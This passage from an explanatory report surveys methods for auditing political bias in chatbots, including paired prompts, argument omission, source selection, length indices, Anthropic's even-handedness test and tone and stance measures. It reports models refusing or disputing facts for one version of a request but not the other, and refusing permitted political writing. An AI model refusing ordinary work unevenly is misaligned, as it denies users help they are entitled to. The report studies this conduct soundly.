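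Refusing consistently also makes a model look fair. Abboud and colleagues scored each pair of answers for uneven treatment on a scale from 0 to 15. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average of the seven models, 2.87, partly because it so often refused both versions of a request. A model that refused everything would have no one-sided refusals, but it would be useless. Qwen3.5-122B had the highest average, 4.96, which fell to 3.56 without the pairs that included a refusal. Much of its unevenness therefore came from answering one version and refusing the other.

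In 22.3 percent of pairs, Qwen3.5-122B also disputed the scenario's facts for one country but not the other. Abboud and colleagues suspect this happens because a model has information about the real conflict and so treats one version as plausible and the other as false. Telling the models to accept the stated facts reduced these one-sided objections, which supports that explanation.

Whether these objections count as gatekeeping bias depends on the request. If a user asks why fraud decided the 2020 American election, a model should correct the premise, but there is no equivalent correction to make when someone asks why Biden won. The *Poli-Bias* scenarios, however, are hypothetical, mostly set in 2028, and ask for a legal analysis of stipulated facts. A user who gets a history lesson instead misses the analysis that the user with the other version received.

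### Answers that leave out one side

A Washington Post audit published in June 2026 tested which arguments models include in their answers. The newspaper asked six models 30 political questions from an earlier study, on subjects such as the death penalty, taxes on the wealthy and single-payer healthcare. Standing instructions limited each answer to 30 words. The Post's staff then labelled by hand whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

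OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The figure was 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 percent for Grok 4.3. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on "conservative principles", gave left-only answers half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave left-only answers 7 percent of the time and presented both sides in the other 93 percent.

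Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that Grok also gave right-only answers 33 percent of the time. Out of 30 questions, Grok gave 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only ones. The coin-toss test gives a probability of about 0.83, so the audit is no evidence that Grok leans left overall. It does provide evidence of a lean in GPT-5.5, whose answers split 24 to 1.

An answer that gives only left-leaning arguments has omitted something only if a right-leaning argument belonged in it. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique that also repeated the experiment, argues that opposing conquest is hardly a sign of left-wing bias, because most Republicans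 would oppose it too.

Noels and colleagues treat a fact about a political figure as expected if at least 80 percent of the models that described the person included it, and count its absence from another model's answer as soft censorship. By that rule, the five models that gave no argument for conquest omitted nothing. The rule is easy to apply, but like any comparison among chatbots, it misses an argument that nearly all of them leave out. It may also penalize models for writing shorter answers. A list of arguments drawn up by advocates on each side before the test would avoid the first problem, though someone would still have to choose the advocates.

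The audit's other weakness is its word limit. The critique reproduced the Post's results fairly closely with the original instructions, then relaxed them in steps. The table gives the share of left-only answers.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's audit | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Repeated without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Repeated without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
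| Same, with fringe questions removed | 15.8% | 0% |

The instructions also specified ninth-grade language and no title for "the essay". The critique suggests that the word "essay" may have prompted models to argue one side, although that effect was within the margin of error. In the last row, the questions change instead of the conditions for answering them. It includes only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

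Most people don't ask for political answers in 30 words, so the 80 percent figure is a poor guide to what ChatGPT's users normally read. But the word limit can't fully explain the figure, since Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words almost every time. It is also informative to see which argument a model keeps when it has room for only one, and that choice would matter in a voice assistant or a one-line search summary.

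These results help with the harder problem of deciding whether a left-only answer is an omission or an endorsement. For example, one answer on the death penalty might say only, "Courts sometimes convict innocent people, and an execution cannot be reversed." Another might add, "so the country should abolish it." Both answers show gatekeeping bias because they leave out the other side's arguments, but only the second shows statement bias, because it also takes a position. A label based only on which arguments appear would be "left-only" for both.

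Giving the model more room can distinguish an omission from a preference. If the missing arguments then appear and the answer stays neutral between them, the short answer only omitted them. If they appear and the answer still sides with the left, the model already had a preference. GPT-5.5 fits the second case better. In the critique, two newer models rescored the answers GPT-5.5 gave to the non-fringe questions without the Post's instructions. Only 21.1 percent failed to present right-leaning arguments in substance, but 72.6 percent showed at least some preference for the left. For Claude Opus 4.8, 29.5 percent of answers showed such a preference, and all of them gave right-leaning views substantive consideration. Gemini's 93 percent should be read with the same caution because, as a commenter on the critique pointed out, a model could mention both sides every time and still always choose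 the left-wing policy.

Whether an answer includes an argument is a matter of degree. The two models that graded the critique's answers gave different grades mostly on those written without the word limit. Claude Fable 5 sometimes graded an answer as two-sided because it discussed right-leaning ideas, even though the answer gave them little credence. GPT-5.6 Sol graded more strictly. An auditor has to decide in advance whether "some people disagree" counts as including an argument. It seems better to require at least one reason, since a user can't weigh an objection without knowing what it is.

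The audit doesn't show why the models differ. The Decoder notes that Grok's answer on transgender rights was exclusively right-leaning and matched Elon Musk's public position, and takes this as a sign that someone had intervened, though one answer is weak evidence for that. In *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, Hindi (2026) reports that Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, would like companies to be clear about their "current value systems".

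### Which outlets a chatbot draws on

When a chatbot searches the web, the auditor can see which pages it cites but not all the pages it passed over, so the problem of the hidden pool arises here too. One solution is to compare the chatbot with another system that searches the same web.

Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, used Google News for this purpose. Every evening for a week in May 2025, they asked three models with web access for the ten latest news articles on each of 24 topics, including the Gaza war and American tariffs. They then looked up how Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent watchdog, rated each outlet's political lean and factual reliability.

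Google News showed an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic over the week. GPT-4o-Mini showed 11.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 13.1. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed 15.2, which was not significantly fewer than Google News. All three models gave less prominence to the New York Times and the Guardian than Google News did. Claude more often linked to official bodies and campaigning organizations, including the White House, the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch.

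GPT-4o-Mini also concentrated its links on fewer outlets. Minici and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is zero when every outlet appears equally often and approaches 1 when a single outlet gets all the links. If four outlets shared ten links 7, 1, 1 and 1, the index would be 0.45. This is strictly coverage bias among the outlets the model linked to, but an outlet that appears once in a hundred answers is nearly excluded.

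GPT-4o-Mini and Claude showed more right-leaning outlets than Google News, and Gemini slightly more left-leaning ones, which doesn't fit the usual picture of left-leaning chatbots. Describing the imagined reader as left-wing or right-wing, rich or poor, made no significant difference. However, *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) summarizes earlier research suggesting that Google's search results and top stories favour left-leaning sources. If Google News does the same, GPT-4o-Mini and Claude may have been nearer the centre than Google News.

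The task also affects which sources a model cites. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) had two search-enabled GPT-4o models check political claims, and found that they tended to cite left-leaning sources with high credibility ratings. They most often cited PolitiFact, a fact-checking site that the study's ratings put somewhat left of centre. A preference for specialist or reliable sources can therefore produce a political lean as a side effect. The user still gets a lopsided selection of sources, but forcing an even split could mean citing worse evidence.

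Reliability ratings can also be disputed. The outlets Claude chose were slightly less factual than those on Google News according to Media Bias/Fact Check's scores, but all three models chose more reliable outlets than Google News did according to Wikipedia editors' list of reliable sources.

An outlet's lean is only a rough guide to what the user reads. A left-leaning newspaper may fairly present the case for the death penalty, and a chatbot may quote a conservative magazine only to rebut it. Minici and colleagues asked the models for lists of links and did not study how they used sources in answers to contested questions. The three models are also well over a year old, so the results are more useful for learning how to measure source selection than for judging today's chatbots.

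In a more recent study, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of their answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" and that nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. If those errors are the accuracy failures, more than half of the election answers failed only on bias or source selection, but the combined figure doesn't separate the two.

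A survey of what people read can provide a list of outlets that a language model could have cited. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined a public AI service in Iceland and matched the outlets it cited to a national survey covering eleven outlets. Outlets with right-leaning audiences received 57 percent of the matched citations, though an outlet's audience may lean further than its reporting. Comparing the citations with the survey also revealed that the service never cited RÚV, the state-funded broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source, in 287 answers based on web search. The cause could be technical, for instance if RÚV's site blocked the search tool.

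## Coverage bias in the length and depth of answers

A model that presents both sides of a dispute can still show coverage bias by giving one side more space or detail. A chatbot's answer on abolishing the death penalty may devote three paragraphs to wrongful convictions and one sentence to retribution. An attentive reader can see this imbalance because both sides appear in the same answer. The bias is harder to see if two users each request a persuasive essay, one for abolition and one against, and the first gets a detailed case while the second gets a thin one. Neither user sees the other's essay, so only an auditor who sends both prompts as a matched pair can find the difference.

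### An index of length

The simplest measure is a word count. If *L* is the number of words for the left-wing side and *R* the number for the right-wing side, the index is (*L* − *R*)/(*L* + *R*). An answer with 120 words for abolition and 80 against it scores 40/200, or 0.2. The left-wing side has 60 percent of the words in this example, and the index is always twice the difference between that side's share and 50 percent. For a matched pair, *L* and *R* are the lengths of the two answers.

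The index is 0 when both sides get equal space and 1 or −1 when one side gets no words. An answer with either extreme score has left a side out, which is gatekeeping bias. The left-only answers in the Washington Post audit would all score 1.

Within a single answer, the auditor has to decide which side each sentence belongs to. Background, such as the number of states that still execute prisoners, belongs to neither side and can stay out of the count. Rebuttals are harder to classify. Suppose the 80 words on the case for the death penalty include 30 that explain why the evidence on deterrence is weak. Those words are about a right-wing argument but support the left. If the auditor moves them to the other side, the count becomes 150 words against 50, and the index rises from 0.2 to 0.5 although the answer hasn't changed.

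### Why length is a poor measure of depth

The extra words in a longer answer may add no information, since a model can restate the question, announce its argument and repeat its conclusion. The index counts all of these words.

Caveats distort the index in a way that matters more for politics. Suppose a model writes one 300-word essay for the death penalty and another against it, but opens the one in favour with 60 words about how controversial the subject is. The index is zero if the auditor counts every word. If the auditor counts only the words that make each case, the totals are 240 and 300, and the index is 0.11.

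Some arguments also take longer to state. "Courts sometimes convict innocent people, and an execution cannot be reversed" is a complete argument in 11 words. A fair account of the argument that executions deter murder takes more words, because it depends on comparing places with and without the death penalty, and on what else changed there in the same years. To make the word counts equal, a model would have to pad the first argument or cut the second short.

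Instead of counting words, an auditor could count the distinct reasons on each side, or only the reasons that come with evidence. This measures depth better, but three weak reasons are not better than one strong one, so someone still has to judge quality. Word counts remain useful as a quick first check, since a grader's politics can't affect them and the auditor can use large gaps in length to choose which answers to read.

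### How refusals distort the index

The model in the earlier example of 100 matched pairs answered 94 of the left-wing prompts and 87 of the right-wing ones. Suppose every answer is 200 words long. The average length of the answers it gave is then the same on both sides, so the index is zero. If the auditor also counts each refusal as an answer of zero words, the totals are 18,800 words for the left and 17,400 for the right, and the index is 1,400/36,200, or about 0.04.

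Averaging the index pair by pair gives a third result. The index is 0 in the 85 pairs where the model answered both prompts, 1 in the nine where it refused only the right-wing prompt, and −1 in the two where it refused only the left-wing one. The four pairs where it refused both prompts have no index, because they contain no words to divide by. The average over the remaining 96 pairs is 7/96, or about 0.07.

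A combined figure can also hide two opposite biases. If the same model wrote 216 words for each right-wing prompt it answered, the right-wing total would be 18,792 words and the combined index would be practically zero, even though the model refused right-wing prompts more often and wrote longer answers to those it accepted. It seems better to report one-sided refusals separately and to calculate the length index only from pairs where the model answered both prompts.

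Even then, the remaining pairs may not be typical. If a model refuses the right-wing requests it would have handled worst, those pairs will look more balanced than the full set would have.

### Anthropic's paired evaluation

Anthropic's test of political even-handedness uses a model grader to compare the depth of answers directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports results for the two, which are versions of one model. Fable is open to everyone, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The test has 1,350 matched pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine types of task. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation for the public version of the test, the topics come from American politics. The prompts use phrases such as "argue that", "what research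 backs up the position that" and "tell me a funny story arguing that".

A Claude model grades the answers and produces three scores:

- **Even-handedness.** The grader decides whether answer A is better, answer B is better or the two are similarly helpful. The score is the share of pairs for which it gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half. For arguments, the criteria are evidence and persuasiveness. For explanations, they are comprehensiveness, clarity and accuracy.
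- **Opposing perspectives.** The grader rates from 1 to 5 how much an answer acknowledges counterarguments and uncertainty, and a 4 or 5 counts as acknowledging them.
- **Refusals.** The grader rates how far the answer complies with the request. Caveats and apologies don't count as refusal if the model does what the user asked.

Without a system prompt, even-handedness rose from 94.9 percent for Claude Mythos 5 to 98.3 percent for Mythos 5.1, and refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. With 1,350 pairs, chance would typically move the difference between two such scores by about 0.7 points, so it is unlikely to explain a gain of 3.4 points. Anthropic attributes the gain to more even treatment of requests for humorous stories that argue for a political position and requests to convince the user of one.

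Most users of Anthropic's chatbot, claude.ai, probably noticed no change. Its system prompt tells the model to engage evenly with different viewpoints, and with that prompt Fable 5.1 scored about the same as other recent Claude models. The gain matters more to developers who build on the model without such instructions. Anthropic has since upgraded both versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

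The even-handedness score does not measure which side a model favours. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent, failing about 23 of the 1,350 pairs. Its score would be the same whether 12 of those failures favoured the left and 11 the right, which would mean it has no lean, or all 23 favoured the left, which would mean it has a small one.

The score also mixes coverage with gatekeeping. If a model writes an essay for one side and refuses to write one for the other, the two responses are not similarly helpful, so the refusal should lower the even-handedness score as well as raise the refusal rate. Some of the improvement in Mythos 5.1 may come from fewer one-sided refusals rather than better-matched answers. The length index has the same problem when refusals count as zero words.

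The opposing perspectives score is harder to interpret. Anthropic's system cards treat higher scores as better, but the documentation describes a 5 as an answer so hedged that its position is hard to identify, which would be of little use to someone who asked for a campaign speech. The score is also an average of the two answers in each pair, so a model that hedged mainly on conservative requests could score the same as one that hedged equally on both sides.

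Hedging and balance can also change independently. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier model, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 offered opposing perspectives nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6, while their even-handedness scores were within about a percentage point of each other. Those tests used the claude.ai system prompt, so Sonnet 5's refusal rate of 4.7 percent is not directly comparable with the 2.1 percent for Mythos 5.1, which was tested without a system prompt. Anthropic also adjusts the test between system cards, and one small change to how it grades answers in unusual formats slightly shifted the older models' scores.

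The prompts also differ from most of what people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.5 percent of American conversations on claude.ai concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Questions about where candidates stood were more common. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share about elections or voting was above 5 percent on Election Day, and that most people still wanted information. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in obscure contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures.

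In these conversations, a single answer has to cover every candidate or both sides of a measure. The paired test mostly uses requests that already take a side, so a model could score 98 percent on it and still describe one candidate's platform in more detail than another's.

### A company that grades its own model

Anthropic trained the model, wrote the prompts and the grading criteria, and used a Claude model as the grader. A grader bias towards Claude's style shouldn't favour either side, because both answers in a pair come from the same model. A political slant shared by the tested model and the grader is a more serious concern. If Claude models learned the case for gun rights poorly in training, the tested model may write a thin essay and the grader may not detect what is missing.

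Anthropic compared its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with OpenAI's GPT-5 on a sample of 250 prompts. The two models agreed 92 percent of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed. Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed 85 percent of the time. The models therefore agreed more often than people did, though graders that agree can still share a bias.

Some of the 92 percent agreement would also be expected by chance, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would agree 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but 0.76 between Sonnet 4.5 and another Claude model, Opus 4.1. The overall even-handedness scores that the graders gave the tested models followed the same pattern, with a correlation above 0.99 between the two Claude graders and 0.86 between Sonnet 4.5 and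 GPT-5. How a model compares with others therefore depends somewhat on which company's model grades it.

GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most when grading Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic examined the disagreement and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagree, or in which both answers were helpful but one had deeper arguments, better evidence or a clearer structure. Claude failed these pairs. Claude's standard is better for measuring coverage bias, because an answer without substance doesn't really cover its side. But it also made Anthropic's grader stricter than OpenAI's with a competitor's model, and the explanation for the difference comes from Anthropic.

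The best remedy is for someone outside Anthropic to repeat the test. Anthropic has published the prompts and grading instructions, so others can run them with a different grader. However, any developer can now train a model on the same prompts, which would make a high score weaker evidence of how the model handles other requests.

One small outside check, which used different prompts, appears in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run website The Stochastic Parrot. The site reports that Anthropic gave its newer Claude 5.5 models a score of 99 percent. It sent 36 matched pairs of prompts to two of those models, and a grader from another company judged 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. A result of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 81 to 99 percent, so the check is evidence against a gross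 imbalance but can't distinguish a model that scores 95 percent from one that scores 99.

### News articles from a balanced set of opinions

In Anthropic's test, the user picks a side. Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, studied how models write a single text from the views of both sides. They gave seven models sets of ten interview statements, each from an invented person, on topics such as gun control or the minimum wage, and asked for news articles based on them. Some sets had five left-leaning and five right-leaning statements, while others were split as unevenly as nine to one. The models wrote 10,850 articles on 31 topics.

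A GPT-4o grader gave points to the headline, each person quoted and the overall narrative, negative for the left and positive for the right. An article counted as neutral only if its total was zero. When the opinions were evenly split, 6.5 to 23.9 percent of articles were neutral, depending on the model.

Those figures exaggerate the problem for two reasons. First, the system prompt described the model as a reporter "who does not strive for neutral coverage" and who could leave out statements to support a personal stance, so the instructions called for a slanted article. Second, the scoring makes neutrality hard to reach. The headline and the narrative each contribute −2, 0 or 2 points, and each person quoted contributes 1 or 3 points in either direction, so an article that quotes an odd number of people can never total zero. For example, an article with a neutral headline and narrative that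 quotes three people on the left and two on the right can count as left-biased.

The direction of the articles is more informative, because the instructions and the scoring were the same for both sides. Across all the splits of left-wing and right-wing opinions, which balance out overall, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote 963 left-leaning articles and 540 right-leaning ones. GPT-4o wrote 766 and 733. The DeepSeek model was also 25 percentage points more likely to write a left-leaning article from a mostly right-wing set of opinions than a right-leaning article from a mostly left-wing set. For GPT-4o this difference was close to zero.

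GPT-4o's near balance is surprising. When Yoo and Shin first made each model choose repeatedly between a left-wing and a right-wing statement, GPT-4o chose the left-wing one 98 percent of the time, more than any other model. Its stated preferences poorly predicted how it covered the news, much as the journalists' politics had poorly predicted which candidates they would interview.

The study's counts of quotations make it possible to calculate the coverage index with quotations in place of words. The result depends on whether one counts the people quoted or the views they express:

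| Model | Index by the politics of the person quoted | Index by the view in the quotation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (32 billion parameters) | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The two columns differ because the models often presented a person from one side as holding the other side's view. For example, an interviewee called Hannah made a right-leaning statement but appeared in the article as a supporter of left-leaning policies. Such reversals made up 33 to 38 percent of each model's quotations. In the DeepSeek model's articles, two-thirds of the reversals turned a right-wing speaker into a left-wing one. An auditor who only counted the people the DeepSeek model quoted from each side would have found almost perfect balance.

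The rate of reversals may differ in ordinary use. The prompt required exact direct quotations, but it also allowed the model to "combine, reorder, or rewrite statements" to fit its stance. Yoo and Shin checked the grader against two people, who agreed with it almost perfectly, but the check covered only 150 articles about immigration, all by a single model. All seven models are also well behind those that people use today. Whatever the exact rate, equal numbers of quotations indicate equal coverage only if the quotations are faithful.

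### How often a chatbot names each party

Before an election, an auditor can also count how often a chatbot's answers name each party. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) reports such a count for four search engines and two chatbots, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers collected the data in the week before each of two 2024 elections, the European Parliament election and the American presidential election. Their questions named no party and revealed no preference, for example "What are the best European Parliament parties?"

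For the European election, they asked the chatbots the questions in the main languages of Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal, and sorted the parties and politicians in the answers into five groups from radical left to radical right. They compared each group's share of the mentions with its result in the previous election, its standing in the polls and its share of press coverage. An even split would have been a poor standard because the groups differed greatly in size.

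ChatGPT named the radical right more often than its past election results or its polling would predict, but not more often than the press did. It also named the Greens more often than most of the comparisons would predict. Google's search results leaned much further toward the radical right, whose share of mentions was 30 percentage points above its polling and 17 points above its share of press coverage. ChatGPT had no web access in this study, so it could not simply have been repeating that week's search results.

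For the American election, Damião and colleagues counted political issues as well as parties and politicians, because neutral questions in a two-party system were likely to bring up both parties. The chatbots' answers rarely named parties or politicians. ChatGPT brought up issues that matter mostly to Republican voters almost twice as often as those that matter mostly to Democrats, but overall its coverage of issues was fairly close to their importance in public surveys.

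The evidence on chatbots consists of only 205 answers, and the 128 from Europe average about 13 for each chatbot in each country. Damião and colleagues also excluded refusals, which were considerably more common in some countries than in others. The shares therefore describe only the questions that the chatbots answered, a distortion that also affects word counts.

Counting names is also a cruder measure than counting words, because it ignores what the answer says about each party. Damião and colleagues did not measure tone, and they accept that many mentions could be negative. They cite evidence that visibility influences votes regardless of tone, though Eberl and colleagues found no clear effect of visibility in the 2013 Austrian campaign. The results are also compatible with the many studies that find a left-leaning tendency in chatbots. Those studies mostly relied on asking models for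 opinions, and a chatbot could name the radical right most often while describing it least favourably.

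## Statement bias in tone, word choice and endorsement

A chatbot can give both sides of a dispute equal space and the same number of arguments and still favour one of them. It may say outright that one side is right, describe that side's supporters more warmly, or use words that make the other side's arguments sound doubtful. These are all forms of statement bias, but they need separate measures because a test that detects one can easily miss the others.

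### One answer, slanted in different ways

Suppose a user asks about a court ruling on the death penalty, and a chatbot replies: "The court upheld the death penalty. Many supporters say that executions deter some murderers. Many opponents say that courts convict innocent people. A later court could reverse the ruling." Each side gets one argument, in a sentence of eight words. Changing a word or two can slant the answer toward abolition:

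| What changes | Original words | Slanted words |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | "A later court could reverse the ruling" | "A later court should reverse the ruling" |
| Tone | "Many supporters", "Many opponents" | "Vengeful supporters", "Compassionate opponents" |
| Word choice | "supporters say", "opponents say" | "supporters claim", "opponents note" |

Each of the four versions has 29 words and the same two arguments, so the length index is always zero. The Washington Post's audit labelled answers by the arguments they contained, so it would have counted all four as two-sided.

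"Should" is open endorsement because it states what ought to happen. The adjectives change how each side comes across, but not what the answer recommends. "Claim" casts doubt on the deterrent effect, while "note" presents wrongful convictions as fact.

That last difference may be justified, because courts have certainly convicted innocent people, while researchers still dispute whether executions deter murder. Using different verbs for the two sides is slanted only if the difference doesn't match the evidence for their claims. If the opponents had argued that executions make murder more common, "note" would have been as misleading for them as for the supporters.

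### Finer kinds of biased wording

The Media Bias Taxonomy of Spinde and colleagues puts statement bias in a different group from linguistic bias, which it divides into five types:

| Type of linguistic bias | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing bias | Uses one-sided terms or adjectives that add a judgement | "pro-life" or "anti-abortion" |
| Epistemological bias | Makes a statement sound more or less believable | "claimed", "realized" |
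| Connotation bias | Names the same thing with different associations | "estate tax" or "death tax" |
| Bias by semantic properties | Changes the structure of the sentence | "The gunmen shot the opposition leader" or "The shooting killed the opposition leader" |
| Linguistic intergroup bias | Describes an act or generalizes about character | "A is punching B" or "A is aggressive" |

In the death penalty answer, "claim" shows epistemological bias and "vengeful" shows framing bias. "Should" fits the taxonomy's narrower idea of statement bias, in which writers add their own opinions. But statement bias in this sense is hard to separate from word choice, since the taxonomy's example is a protest that one writer calls "peaceful" and another "disruptive". For chatbots, it is simpler to treat the five types as ways of producing statement bias.

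An auditor could use a list of loaded words to catch "death tax", but not the last two types in the table, which don't depend on loaded words. If a chatbot writes that one party's marchers "threw bottles" and that the other party's marchers "are violent", each description may be accurate. The auditor can detect the slant only by asking about the same act by both groups and comparing the answers.

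### Why endorsement and tone need separate measures

Researchers measure endorsement with stance classifiers, which label whether a text supports a given position. *Stance Detection* (2023) defines stance as how a person would answer a proposition, and sentiment as positive or negative emotion. A text can express positive sentiment and still oppose its target, as in "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) describes a tweet that expresses negative sentiment toward Hillary Clinton but supports her, and another that opposes legal abortion without emotional language.

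Chatbots tend to write calmly, so their endorsements probably resemble the abortion tweet more than the Trump tweet. Replacing "could" with "should" in the death penalty answer would hardly change its sentiment score, although it would turn a description into a recommendation.

Someone must choose a stance classifier's target in advance. According to *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026), the usual labels are "favor", "against" and "neither", applied to a specified person, event, claim or policy. The choice of target can reverse the result, since an answer might oppose the court's ruling on legal grounds and still support the death penalty. Classifiers can also mistake a quoted view for the model's own, especially when an answer explains one side's case at length before giving the other's.

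Using a language model as the classifier does not remove these problems. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) showed 26 models the headline and first paragraph of about 1,000 news articles and asked them to place each article on a seven-step scale from far left to far right. The models correctly identified 19 percent of the far-left articles but only 2 percent of the far-right ones, and on average placed articles about a quarter of a step too far left. The reference labels came from ratings by media monitors and don't capture how each article frames its subject, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Still, an auditor who uses a model to judge political lean should check its errors on each side separately.

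### Why negative tone may not be slant

Sentiment scores measure tone better than endorsement, but they don't show whether the subject deserved the criticism. Suppose a model describes ten politicians from each of two parties, and a grader scores each description −1 for negative, 0 for neutral or +1 for positive. Descriptions of politicians with no scandals average 0.3 in both parties. But courts have convicted two politicians from the first party of bribery, and their descriptions each score −1. The first party's average is therefore 0.04, compared with 0.3 for the second.

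The model has treated the parties alike, and the gap comes entirely from the convictions. Softening its account of the bribery to bring the averages closer would introduce a slant. A fairer test compares convicted politicians from each party, or uses a matched pair in which an invented politician has the same record but a different party.

Budak, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Fair and Balanced?*, started with 803,146 stories from fifteen major American outlets. They found little difference in how the outlets presented topics, except for political scandals, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. When an outlet favored a party, it generally did so by criticizing the other party rather than praising its own. An auditor who looks only for praise would therefore miss much of this bias.

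One solution is to report tone and political lean separately. *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) does this for news articles, using a language model to score both. It defines lean as how far an article fits the views, policies or concerns of either party, and tone as the article's emotional slant. A grim report on a bribery trial can then count as negative without counting as partisan.

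### Rozado's combined score

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) combined four measures so that the result would not depend on any single one. The report, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, covered 20 conversational models and six base models, which are trained on raw text without post-training. It also included LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, two experimental models deliberately trained to lean left and right, respectively. Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 comments on each of 290 public figures, for a total of 5,160 texts per model.

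The first measure compared these texts with the vocabulary of the US Congress. Rozado selected the 1,000 two-word phrases that most distinguished each party from the other in congressional remarks between 2010 and 2022. Democrats favoured phrases such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and Republicans favoured "illegal immigrants" and "tax increases". Rozado then used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much each model's use of the phrases differed from each party's. The divergence is 0 when two sets of frequencies are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they don't overlap.

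Suppose the list contained only "estate tax" and "death tax", and Democrats used them in a ratio of 90 to 10, Republicans 40 to 60 and a model 80 to 20. The model's divergence would be about 0.014 from the Democrats and 0.125 from the Republicans. Subtracting the second number from the first gives a score of −0.11, and a negative score means that the model's word choice is closer to the Democrats'.

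All 20 conversational models were closer to the Democrats in vocabulary. The base models leaned the same way, but much less. To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets and compared the results with the outlets' political bias ratings from the company AllSides. The two correlated strongly (0.80).

But many of the phrases name topics rather than opinions about them. "The minimum wage destroys jobs" contains a Democratic phrase but makes a conservative argument. The measure therefore partly reflects which subjects a model brings up, which is closer to coverage or gatekeeping. Neutral wording can also look partisan. "Estate tax" is the tax's official name, but a study Rozado cites found that left-leaning outlets used it more. Rozado acknowledges that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday language, which would help explain why even RightwingGPT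 sounded only slightly Republican.

For the other three measures, Rozado did the following:

- **Policy views.** GPT-4o-mini labelled each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. All the conversational models' recommendations were mostly left-leaning.
- **Tone.** GPT-4o-mini scored the sentiment of the comments on public figures. The conversational models were more positive about figures on the left.
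- **Questionnaires.** Each model took three political tests ten times. The conversational models scored left of centre on average on both economic and social questions, while the base models scored near the centre.

The policy measure comes closest to measuring endorsement, but its prompts asked for proposals, so it can't show how often a model offers an opinion unasked. The tone measure doesn't separate bias from the effect of scandals. One prompt asked for "the most important facts to know" about a politician, which would naturally bring up a criminal conviction, and Rozado grouped the public figures by their politics without matching their records.

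Rozado then put the four results on a common scale, by subtracting each measure's average and dividing by its standard deviation, and averaged them for each model. Google made both the least slanted model, the small Gemma 1.1 2B, and the most slanted, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Counting from the least slanted, Grok came second, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sixth and GPT-4o seventeenth. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the ranking is a poor guide to current ones.

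The combined score is useful for finding models that lean the same way on every measure, but less useful for finding out what is wrong with a model, since opposite leans in vocabulary and tone can cancel out. A score of zero means that a model is typical of those tested, not that it is neutral. Agreement among the four measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of them use the same generated texts and two use the same grader. Rozado accepts that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking.

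### How neutral are "neutral" news summaries?

An auditor can also study statement bias without asking a model for its views. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) used 1,018 political events that left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets had all covered. They gave four models the centrist article on each event and asked for a neutral summary. They used another model to convert the summaries and articles into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They then calculated whether each summary was more similar to the left-wing article or the right-wing one.

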